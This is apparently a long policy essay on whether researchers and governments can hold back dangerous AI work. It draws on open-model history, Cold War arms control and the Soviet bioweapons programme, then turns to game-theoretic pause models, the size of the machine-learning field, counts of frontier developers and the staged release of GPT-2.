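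The training compute figures in the table are rough estimates, based on the usual rule of thumb of about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (word or part of a word) of training text. BLOOM was built by BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers, most of them volunteers.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Training compute relative to GPT-3 | Who supplied the machines |
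|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion | about 5% | Google, free of charge |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | about 18% | CoreWeave, a cloud company |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 176 billion | about 120% | French public research bodies |

Volunteers took about 26 months to match GPT-3 in size, and depended throughout on machines donated by Google, CoreWeave and the French state. Any of the three could have refused to help, but all wanted open research to succeed. Unlike DNA suppliers, they also had no customary list of dangerous orders to check requests against.

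Hobbyists no longer need such donations, because companies publish the weights of models they have trained at great expense. In 2023 university researchers adapted a 65-billion-parameter model in 24 hours on a single graphics card. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, passed one million models in September 2024 and two million about a year later, although many are variations of far fewer originals. A Reddit forum for people who run language models on their own computers had about half a million members by then. Anyone with the weights can alter a model, including the behaviour its developer trained into it, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

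Hosting platforms can limit the spread of dangerous work by people whom professional sanctions don't reach. In 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher, who has a doctorate in machine learning, adapted EleutherAI's GPT-J using posts from a notoriously hateful section of the forum 4chan, then let the model post there as though it were human. Hundreds of researchers signed a letter condemning this, but he had no university post to lose. Hugging Face blocked further downloads, which limited the model's spread, though people had already downloaded it more than a thousand times.

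### When amateurs catch up

Amateurs can lag behind professionals for long enough that restraint succeeds. In 1974 there was no community of garage biologists who could have broken the recombinant DNA moratorium, which lasted only seven months. If a company withholds a model for two years so that others can prepare for spam or fraud, volunteers who need 26 months to match it do not defeat the plan, though they would defeat an attempt to keep the capability private permanently.

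An agreement not to make mirror life would be harder to maintain than the skills of today's amateurs suggest, because it has to last for decades. Hobbyists who struggle with routine genetic engineering could not come near making a mirror bacterium now, but over that time better kits and remote laboratories could replace much of the skill they lack. Rules for suppliers would then matter more than any promise among scientists, provided that the rules covered private customers.

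Amateurs can also catch up immediately if a professional group releases the finished product. GPT-J took a great deal of computing power to train, but Kilcher only had to download it. When the dangerous thing is a file, amateurs' lack of money and skill holds them back only until one capable group publishes it.

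## Scientists' networks across rival states

A supplier can refuse an amateur's order for DNA and a funder can refuse a professor's grant, but neither can stop a rival government that pays its own scientists, makes its own materials and keeps the work secret. The physicists of 1940 never had to solve this problem, because both sides in the war were already keeping their results secret. Researchers who want both sides of a peacetime rivalry to hold back from dangerous work have to influence two governments, and a government is more likely to listen to its own scientists than to foreign ones.

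### Epistemic communities

An epistemic community is a network of experts, often from several countries, who advise governments on policy. Haas's *Introduction* (1992) to a journal issue on the subject lists four things that members share: principles that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a common policy project. Members of a profession share knowledge but may not share aims. An interest group has common aims, but it will keep lobbying if the evidence contradicts its position, whereas Haas expects an epistemic community to withdraw from the debate.

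Haas thinks such experts gain influence when governments are uncertain. Officials may not know what their interests are on a technical problem, and they often notice this only in a crisis. They then turn to specialists, whose explanations of cause and effect help shape what the officials want. If the specialists take posts in ministries, their influence can outlast the crisis.

Between rivals, this could lead to restraint in four steps:

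1. Experts on both sides come to the same view of what makes the situation dangerous.
2. They meet privately, where they can argue without committing their governments.
3. They explain the view to their own officials.
4. Each government adopts the policy for its own reasons, so neither appears to be giving in to the other.

A government can order its own laboratories to stop, so restraint through these networks needs the consent of two governments rather than every capable group. But it requires a small number of officials on both sides to accept the experts' view and keep accepting it.

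Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most research on Haas's theory of epistemic communities had looked only at groups of scientists and at single cases. Missile defence, the usual success story, therefore needs to be compared with a case in which a scientists' network failed.

### Missile defence and the Pugwash meetings

In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were both developing anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems to shoot down incoming warheads. A group of American physicists, economists and strategists came to think that defending cities this way was dangerous, because even a weak defence helps whoever attacks first.

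Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and one side can intercept 200. If its enemy fires everything, 800 get through. But if the side with the defence strikes first and destroys 800 missiles on the ground, it can intercept all 200 that the enemy has left. The enemy therefore has a reason to build more missiles and, in a crisis, to fire them before it loses them.

In the same journal issue as Haas's article, the political scientist Emanuel Adler traced how this idea became policy. No two nuclear powers had ever fought a war, so leaders had only theories to guide them. Some of the theorists had access to power, including Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who became President Kennedy's science adviser. Adler credits the experts with preparing negotiating positions, proposing ways to verify compliance, and passing arms-control ideas to the Soviet Union, in a passage quoted in *Adler* (2008), a blog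 post of reading notes.

They passed these ideas on partly through the Pugwash conferences. In July 1957, 22 scientists, three of them Soviet, met in the Nova Scotia village of Pugwash to discuss the nuclear danger. The meetings became regular. Participants attended as individuals and spoke in private, although the Soviet ones needed their government's approval to travel. At a conference in India in 1964, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued for limits on missile defence. The Soviet participants were sceptical, and as late as 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, publicly defended such systems as a way to save lives.

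Discussion continued at Pugwash and in a smaller Soviet–American group that the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty organised. Official negotiations began in 1969. In May 1972 the two governments signed the ABM Treaty, which limited each country to two sites, with 100 interceptors per site. They cut the limit to one site in 1974.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, attribute the experts' success to their agreement on concrete goals, how they presented the issue to the public, and their links to both policymakers and Soviet scientists. The evidence is strongest for the American side. Historians know what Soviet scientists heard at these meetings, but much less about how far it influenced the Soviet leadership.

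### Did the governments need persuading?

Both governments also had ordinary reasons to sign the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Missile defenses were expensive, and an attacker could probably defeat them with decoys or extra warheads. Americans protested against plans to put nuclear-armed interceptors near their cities. In August 1969 President Nixon's system survived a Senate vote only because the vice-president broke a tie. The Soviet Union had reason to fear that American technology would overtake its own.

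*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) adds that people could support the treaty without agreeing on its purpose. The treaty's creators and supporters pursued disarmament, stability and national advantage at the same time, so an official who wanted an advantage over Moscow did not need to believe the experts' theory.

Haas accepts that the distribution of power limits what experts can achieve, and the history of nuclear agreements supports him. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear era. One of them contrasts the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, with the later Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. The treaty became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other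 and both gained from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

Self-interest is enough to explain why each superpower wanted to stop the other from building missile defences, which would have made its own missiles less effective. It does less to explain why each agreed to give up most of its own defences. The experts argued that doing so would not make a country less safe, and they supplied practical terms for an agreement. Without them, the governments might still have reached a deal, but probably a later or different one.

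Soviet leaders did not fully accept the argument against missile defences. They began building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. American satellites spotted it in 1983, before it was finished, and Soviet leaders admitted the breach in 1989. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build defences against smaller states.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

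In April 1972, a month before the ABM Treaty, governments began signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or possessing such weapons. The Soviet Union signed it, then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme.

Yuri Ovchinnikov, a prominent Soviet molecular biologist, helped persuade the country's leaders that genetic engineering could produce new weapons. Officials set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. The wider weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people. Meanwhile, Soviet biologists kept in touch with colleagues abroad, and a few attended the Asilomar conference in 1975.

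Several of the four steps failed. American advisers had told Nixon that biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, and he gave them up in 1969. Soviet leaders believed the weapons were useful and suspected the Americans had kept theirs. Ovchinnikov had the access to officials that Haas's theory requires, but he used it to argue for weapons, and the resulting funding helped Soviet genetics recover from decades of political persecution. Access to officials therefore promotes restraint only if the experts who have it want restraint.

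Private contact also failed to expose the programme, because the scientists who travelled either knew nothing about it or could not talk. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped to persuade Nixon, at first thought this explanation plausible, and Soviet doctors repeated it to American scientists in 1988. Meselson's team could investigate in Sverdlovsk only after the Soviet Union collapsed, and it then showed that the victims had been downwind of the laboratory. Scientists' trust in one another had helped the false explanation to persist. The best information about the programme came from defectors, starting with Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989.

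| | Missile defence | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' beliefs | Americans largely agreed that defences were dangerous, and some Soviet experts came round | Advisers on the two sides disagreed about the weapons' value |
| What a rival could see | Large radars and launch sites | Factories that could be making vaccines |
| Inspections | Satellites were enough | None |
| Result | Thirty years, with one major known breach | About twenty years of secret violation |

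AI lies between these cases. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show what its computers are doing.

### Chinese and Western AI researchers

Since October 2023, Chinese and Western researchers have met in a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computing's Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won the same award for theoretical computer science. They have issued several joint statements:

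- In Beijing, in March 2024, they proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping someone to make weapons of mass destruction. The statement recalled how scientists and governments had cooperated during the Cold War.
- In Venice, in September 2024, they called AI safety a global public good and asked states to prepare for emergencies.
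- In Shanghai, in July 2025, they asked governments to agree on red lines that others could verify.

These researchers agree about the danger partly because the organisers invited people who were worried about it. The wider field is more divided, and Stix and Maas warn that policymakers may treat a divided community as a set of interest groups.

Some participants have good access to officials. Yao is one of China's most honoured scientists, and Xi Jinping wrote to him in 2024. The Chinese and American governments held talks on AI in Geneva that May. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. No public evidence shows that the scientists' meetings led to either step.

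On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The different names may be harmless, since each government needs a policy it can present as its own, or they may mean the two sides expect to discuss different things. The governments planned another exchange by November. Four days after the announcement, Trump promised never to hold the industry back, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI* (2026).

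### Visas, chips and suspicion

Even governments that want to talk to each other make it hard for their researchers to do so. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military. In 2025 the State Department said it would revoke the visas of some Chinese students in sensitive fields, though Trump later said large numbers of Chinese students were welcome. The Wall Street Journal reported that year that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States.

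American export controls have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. They can also apply to sharing controlled technical information with a foreign citizen, even in a conversation inside the United States. Published research is generally exempt, but the details of how to check what a chip is doing may not be. Inspectors would need those details to enforce an agreement.

Research security rules can also make it personally risky for scientists to stay in contact with colleagues in a rival state. Under the China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, American prosecutors charged several academics over their links with China, then dropped some of the cases, including one against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT. When the United States and China renewed their science agreement in December 2024, they limited it to basic research and left out critical and emerging technologies.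 When American companies appeal to competition with China, they may also make such contact look disloyal.

Cold War scientists faced restrictions too, but their governments let them travel because the contacts were useful. But some subjects are harder to discuss than others. Hatz describes a study of US nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. It found that working together on complex safety technologies required a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. A joint statement about red lines requires far less trust than a joint design for inspecting data centres.

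Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, show how much inspection a strict agreement might need. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence as likely to cause human extinction. Their draft treaty between the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require monitoring of those above 10^22. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information and that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

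### When a pause would serve a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) disputes the view of many critics of a moratorium that no self-interested state would stop, because its rival would continue and win. The paper models two states that each choose once whether to race or to pause. A safe victory is worth 1. A safe defeat is worth less, and worth nothing if the winner takes everything. In a catastrophe, both states lose an amount *C*, which can be greater than 1. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if a racing state wins and zero if a pausing state wins.

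Suppose two equally matched states are in a winner-take-all contest where small advantages matter a great deal. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. If one breaks the pause, its chance of winning rises to about 82%, and racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). This is less than 0.5 when *C* is above about 1.6, so neither state then gains by breaking a joint pause.

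A state that expects its rival to race will pause only if *C* is above about 8.9. When *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, the two states would rather both pause than both race, but each will race if it doubts the other will pause. Below 1.6, both race. The table applies Roussel and colleagues' formulas to other equally matched pairs.

| Assumptions | A joint pause is stable if *C* is above | A state pauses even against a racing rival if *C* is above |
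|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, small advantages decisive | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes everything, outcome less predictable | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the value, small advantages decisive | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Unequal states can behave differently. Suppose one would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, and *C* is 2. The laggard races because doing so while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The leader still does better by pausing, because it would probably win anyway and would rather win safely.

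Roussel and colleagues assume that each state is a single rational actor that knows the size of *C* and chooses only once. The 15% risk is a judgment based on surveys of researchers. They leave out secret cheating, and their pause is more attractive than a real moratorium would be because it removes all the danger and still lets one state obtain superintelligence safely. They expect that with more states, pausing would make sense under a narrower range of conditions. Governments would then share the disadvantage that Rees saw in a large scientific community.

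The paper argues that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, citing opinion polls, open letters, and the safety institutes that several countries created from 2023. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised some of those letters, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. These sources show growing public concern, but they are weak evidence of what American and Chinese leaders would sacrifice.

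### How long an agreement lasts if a rival can advance in secret

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, examines the cheating that Roussel and colleagues leave out. He assumes a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The follower gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, there are fewer and fewer new ideas to copy, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. Scher and colleagues give a lower estimate, that an American pause without China might gain about six months.

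If both countries pause, the gap between their AI systems stays the same, but Gan assumes their stock of chips doubles every six months. A secret project that starts later therefore has more computing power and catches up sooner, which leaves the other country less time to discover it and respond.

An agreement to pause has to be worth more to each country than cheating. In Gan's example, a successful pause is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0, and an undetected secret advance 3.2 to the cheater. If the rival detects the cheating in time, the result is an open race. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely detection reaches about 32%, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. Deterrence can work in this model even though a cheater would usually succeed.

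As the time available to detect a violation shrinks, inspections have to become more intensive, which places a greater burden on both countries. The agreement fails once it is worth less to them than an open race.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up in secret | Value of the agreement to each country after inspection costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
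| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of inspection extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents any agreement. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the agreement stays worthwhile for only 10.9 months. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for an agreement to work at the original inspection cost. Plan A, proposed by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, involves a five-year pause by the United States and China, so it would need much cheaper inspection or other safeguards.

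Gan chose the national values and inspection costs as illustrations, so the limit of 18.9 months is not a forecast. He also assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms, that any discovery becomes public, and that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. He counts the money spent on inspection but not the secrets it might reveal, which worried the cooperating nuclear powers.

Scientists could affect some of these quantities. Cheaper chip monitoring would lengthen the agreement, as would joint safety research, which makes cooperation more valuable. Gan estimates that the limit would move to 25.5 months if both countries verifiably did as much safety research as the leader.

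Greater fear of AI does not always help in Gan's model. In his more dangerous scenario, a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, and a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than race. The rival knows this, so the threat to restart does not deter it, however good the inspections are. The threat becomes believable after about six months of safety research, but the agreement is worthwhile only until month 10.4. Roussel and colleagues find that pausing becomes easier as both states fear catastrophe more. But if scientists convinced only one of two rival governments of the danger, they might leave that government less able to deter the other.

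## How large machine learning is, and how few can work at its frontier

Hundreds of thousands of people write computer science papers, many of them about AI. Perhaps twenty or thirty thousand people review submissions to the main machine learning conferences, but only about five companies can train the most capable models. If the American and Chinese governments agreed to pause the most advanced AI projects, they would stop work at those companies, and most people in machine learning could carry on as before.

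### Papers, reviewers and visitors

The three largest general machine learning conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Submissions to NeurIPS's main track grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). NeurIPS (2025) accepted 5,290 of the 2025 submissions. ICLR (2026) reports a 68% rise in submissions in one year, and ICML (2026) received more papers than either of the others.

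| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Earlier submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 9,467 in 2020 |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,357 | 11,603 in 2025 |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | about 12,100 in 2025 |

The last figure comes from a copy of Wikipedia's article *International Conference on Machine Learning*. It is probably close but not exact, since the article's number for 2026 is 3% below the official one.

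Submission totals are a rough guide to the number of people in the field. Each conference rejects about three-quarters of its submissions, and authors often send a rejected paper to the next one, so the same paper can be counted two or three times. AI tools inflate the totals further. ICLR warned, when explaining its rules for 2027, that people can now generate something that looks like a paper without understanding its claims. About 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author among the conference's reviewers. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without review, and the rest were accepted about half as often as papers with an author on the programme committee. But many were excellent, so it would be wrong to dismiss all newcomers.

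The number of reviewers is a better measure of how many people know the subject. NeurIPS had 21,921 technical reviewers in 2025. ICLR lists 21,674 for 2026, but in its review retrospective ICLR (2026) credits the reviews to 18,054 people. The larger figure presumably includes some who signed up and wrote nothing. ICLR's list of reviewers grew by only 18% in the year its submissions grew by 68%. Many people review for more than one conference, so adding the lists together would count them more than once.

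Conference attendance is easier to count but harder to interpret, because it includes students, recruiters and visitors from other industries. When ICML opened in Seoul in July 2026, 20,456 people had registered to attend in person, compared with 2,429 in Sydney in 2017. The Seoul figure is about 136 times the attendance at Asilomar.

### One-time and regular authors

*Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) counted about 309,000 distinct authors on computer science papers on arXiv in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2021. This is too high for machine learning alone, since it includes people who work on subjects such as networks and databases. But AI-related subfields produced about 70% of the growth in computer science papers on arXiv since the early 2010s.

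Most of these authors were recent arrivals. The table splits credit for each paper equally among its authors, so each of four co-authors gets a quarter. The last column is calculated from the figures Li and colleagues give.

| Authors active in 2025 | Number | Papers each in 2025 | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First appeared after 2021 | 203,928 | 0.33 | 44% |
| Appeared before 2021, absent that year | 36,574 | 0.49 | 12% |
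| Active in both 2021 and 2025 | 68,081 | 0.99 | 44% |

Of the people who posted a computer science paper on arXiv in 2021, 56% posted none in 2025. Some may have taken a break or published elsewhere, but many probably wrote a paper or two as students and then left research. A moratorium needs the consent of current researchers, and two-thirds of the authors active in 2025 had not yet posted a computer science paper on arXiv in 2021. If researchers had agreed on a norm that year, most of the people publishing now would have had to learn it since.

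Passing on the field's norms to newcomers might be easier than it sounds. About three-quarters of the people who first posted in arXiv's computer science section between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere, so they were not new to research. Li and colleagues also found that first-time computer science authors who wrote with an established colleague were much more likely to publish again within three years than those in teams made up only of newcomers. Their figures imply about 71% against 52%. The established colleagues may have helped the newcomers to stay, or may have chosen the most promising ones. In either case, many of the people who remain in the field began by working with someone who could have passed on its norms.

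These counts can be too low if two people called Wei Zhang are taken for one author, or too high if one person publishes as both J. Smith and Jane Smith. Mistaking two people for one becomes more common as the field grows, because more people share a name. Li and colleagues checked publication histories as well as names. Researchers can also register for an ORCID, a personal number that separates people with the same name, but few do. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) includes 134,891 people who had written at least one paper on language processing, and fewer than 18% of them had an ORCID on record.

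The average computer science paper on arXiv had 2.6 authors in 2010–2012 and 4.75 in 2023–2025, so some of the growth in the number of authors may come from teams listing people they might once have thanked in a footnote.

### Researchers by country

Nobody keeps a census of AI researchers by country, so most estimates rely on who publishes at or attends the main conferences. ICLR 2026, which met in Rio de Janeiro, had 9,954 participants from 80 countries. Of these, 24% came from the United States and 18% from China, and about two-thirds came from just eight countries. Brazil had more participants than Canada or Switzerland, probably because it was the host. Visas and travel budgets also affect these numbers, although 2,900 people took part online.

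Authorship data depend less on who can travel. MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, studied people with papers at NeurIPS 2022, whom it treated as roughly the top fifth of the field. Of these, 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China, compared with 59% and 11% three years earlier. The estimates are old and leave out people who publish in Chinese or not at all, including staff at companies that keep their methods private. They still show that neither country could restrain the whole field alone.

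### A small core and a large periphery

Regular authors make up a small part of any of these totals. The language-processing study followed a core of 4,181 established, active researchers, about 3% of everyone who had written on the subject. Li and colleagues' figures show a similar pattern across computer science. In 2025 about 2,500 people, fewer than 1% of authors, each earned credit for more than four papers when credit is split among co-authors, which is equivalent to more than sixteen papers with four authors each. Together they produced about 11% of the papers. If Price was right that an invisible college cannot grow much beyond a hundred members, even this group would fill about 25 of them.

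The group of most prolific authors also changes. Only 22% of those 2,500 had been as productive in 2021, although about 90% had already been publishing in the field. A limit accepted only by the most prolific authors of 2021 would not have covered most of the prolific authors of 2025.

The field was much smaller before neural networks became its dominant method. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) identifies 5,359 people who published at ICML or NeurIPS between 2003 and 2012. ICLR accepted 5,357 papers in 2026 alone. A field of a few thousand people who met every year could plausibly have discussed a shared limit on dangerous work, though few of them had much reason to want one at the time.

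Tsinghua University leads the affiliations in Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* with a count of 859. If that counts papers, Tsinghua contributed to 16% of the conference's papers. If it counts each author on each paper, its share is closer to 3%. Either way, no university dominates, so persuading a few departments would leave most of the field unaffected. Citations are more concentrated than papers. A study of all the sciences by Mathias Nielsen and Jens Peter Andersen found that the most-cited 1% of scientists received 21% of citations in 2015, up from 14% in 2000.

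University and company researchers still write many papers together. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) examines arXiv papers whose main category is artificial intelligence. Between 20% and 23% of those on machine learning, computer vision and language processing had authors from both sectors. Measured by co-authorship, the two sectors are well connected, but a professor can write a paper with a company researcher without seeing the company's best model or learning how the company trained it.

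Companies and universities differ much more in computing power. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that companies had built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. Many researchers have since moved to these companies. A university group can test an idea on a small model, but it can rarely afford to test it on the largest ones.

### Which organisations can train a frontier model

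A frontier developer is a company able to train AI models at or near the highest current capability. The number of frontier developers depends on how close to that level a company must be, and the available lists use different criteria.

One common test of whether a model is at the frontier is the amount of computation used to train it. By mid-2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 arithmetic operations, the level at which European law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. That level was demanding when OpenAI trained GPT-4, but a fixed threshold becomes easier to reach every year, so the list keeps growing even if the number of companies at the frontier does not. The list also counts models, and one company may have several.

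Lists of signatories are an imperfect guide to which companies work at the frontier. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, nine of them American and the rest from Canada, China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They included IBM and Samsung, which few people would place at the frontier, but not DeepSeek, whose R1 model drew worldwide attention eight months later.

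A stricter list, limited to companies that regularly release the most capable models, has about five names: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, all American. Some people would drop one or two of these. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and several other Chinese companies are close behind, and Mistral in France is further back. Stanford University's AI Index, which uses a looser test, also puts the United States and China ahead. It counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. About five companies could therefore train the next frontier model, and perhaps ten to twenty could match today's best within a year. Both figures are judgements, and one well-funded newcomer would change them.

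### The effective number of groups

A plain count of companies gives the same weight to one with a third of the field's computing power as to one with a twentieth. Economists who study monopolies instead calculate an effective number of firms. They square each firm's share, add up the squares and divide one by the result.

Suppose seven developers hold 30, 25, 20, 10, 5, 5 and 5% of the computing power for training frontier models. The squares of these shares add up to 0.21, so the effective number of developers is 1/0.21, or about 4.8. The field is as concentrated as one with 4.8 developers of equal size.

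The effective number of developers is useful if the danger grows with the total amount of work. The three largest developers in the example hold 75% of the computing power, so an agreement between them would stop three-quarters of the work. But the effective number can mislead if one release is enough to cause the harm. If one of the 5% developers split into fifty with 0.1% each, the effective number would barely change, from 4.76 to 4.82, while the actual number would rise from seven to 56. If each developer had a 1% chance of defecting in a year, and each were large enough to produce the dangerous result, the chance of at least one defection would rise from 7% to 43%.

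Actual shares are hard to establish because companies rarely disclose how much computing power they devote to training. Several also rent it from cloud companies, so the effective number of data-centre owners would differ from the effective number of developers.

### Few can build the model, but thousands can publish the idea

The number of capable groups also depends on what they would have to stop doing. The table gives rough estimates.

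| What researchers would hold back | Who could do it | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model more capable than any now available | Companies with the largest computing clusters | 5 |
| Matching today's best models within a year | Those companies and their closest followers | 10 to 20 |
| Publishing a better training method | Research groups in universities and companies | 1,700 to 3,400 |
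| Adapting a model whose weights are public | Anyone with some training and a good graphics card | Tens of thousands or more |

The third estimate is based on the 17,199 papers accepted in total at the latest NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML. If an active group places five to ten papers a year at these conferences, there are between 1,700 and 3,400 such groups. This estimate leaves out everyone who publishes only elsewhere, such as on arXiv.

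If five companies each have a 1% chance of defecting in a given year, there is a 95% chance that all of them hold back. If 3,000 research groups were ten times as reliable, with a 0.1% chance each, there would be a 95% chance that at least one published. An agreement among a few companies not to train models above a certain size is therefore conceivable, but an agreement among thousands of groups not to publish useful ideas about training would almost certainly fail unless it relied on more than individual promises.

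The two are connected, because a better idea can reduce the computing power a model needs and so add companies to the first two rows. There is disagreement over how much this matters. If progress comes mostly from larger clusters, the number of frontier developers will stay small even if ideas circulate freely. If it comes mostly from better methods, a limit on large training runs will weaken each year as more groups learn to reach the same capability without exceeding it. Gan's model of a pause is closer to the second view, since the follower in it at first gets most of its progress from the leader's ideas.

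### How quickly others catch up

Developers behind the frontier catch up quickly. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best models by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months. Well-funded companies now produce the leading open-weight models, and they catch up much faster than the volunteers who took 26 months to match GPT-3 in size.

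These estimates could be too short or too long. Developers may tune a model to do well on popular tests, which would make it look closer to the leaders than it is. Companies also use their best models internally before releasing them, so a gap measured between releases may understate their lead. Followers can train their models on the answers of a leader's public model, so the gap might widen if leaders stopped releasing their models.

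The lag affects which companies have to join an agreement to pause. If the five leading developers paused for three months, few followers would catch up in that time. A pause of a year would have to include the ten to twenty companies that could match today's best models. If each company had a 1% chance of defecting per year, the risk of a breach would be about 1% for five companies pausing for three months and 14% for fifteen pausing for a year.

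### Compared with fission and recombinant DNA

By the number of capable groups, frontier AI is closer to nuclear physics in 1939 than to molecular biology in 1974.

| | Fission, March 1939 | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Frontier AI models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable groups | 2 | Perhaps a few dozen, though nobody counted | About 5 |
| What a newcomer needed | Ingenuity and a strong radioactive source | Ordinary laboratory skill, after Boyer's method | A vast computing cluster and the money to run it |
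| How quickly others followed | Groups in at least four countries within a year | Almost any competent laboratory from 1973 | Open-weight models four to seven months behind |

The comparison is only partly reassuring. The physicists had fewer capable groups than AI has now, yet one refusal from Paris was enough to defeat their effort to hold back. The biologists had more, but they held back for seven months. The AI frontier is easier to monitor than either field was, because working there requires large, expensive data centres, which are harder to hide than Joliot's bench experiments.

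A company is also much larger than a laboratory of the 1930s. Joliot, Halban and Kowarski could settle their reply to Szilard among themselves, whereas a frontier developer employs hundreds or thousands of people. Its managers decide whether to train a model, so it counts as one group for that decision. But many of its staff know its methods well enough to describe them to outsiders, so keeping an idea secret requires the cooperation of many more than five parties.

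## How machine learning researchers have received limits on publication

Thousands of research groups could publish a better training method, so keeping one secret would require nearly all of them to accept a norm against publishing it. Machine learning researchers have rarely had to say whether they wanted such a norm, and most of those occasions were between 2018 and 2021. Their reactions then give some idea of how cohesive the field is and what its members agree on.

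### GPT-2 and the students who copied it

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full version and most of the training data because it feared malicious uses. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called this an experiment in responsible disclosure.

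The next day, Jeremy Howard wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that academics who work on language processing had reacted mostly negatively. Some claimed that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had kept it back only to attract press coverage. In making these complaints, they were denying that GPT-2 was dangerous, not arguing that dangerous results should be published.

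In May OpenAI settled on a "staged release", in which it would publish larger and larger versions of GPT-2 while selected research institutions studied the risks. When MIT Technology Review reported on the plan that August, researchers were still divided over whether it was a sensible precaution or a publicity stunt. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, the company would release the full model within a few months unless misuse of the version then available or a partner's findings changed the plan.

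| 2019 | Largest version OpenAI had released | Share of full size | What others were doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 8% | Academics were objecting |
| May | 355 million | 23% | A student in Munich was training a full-size copy |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Two students at Brown University published a full-size copy |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | |

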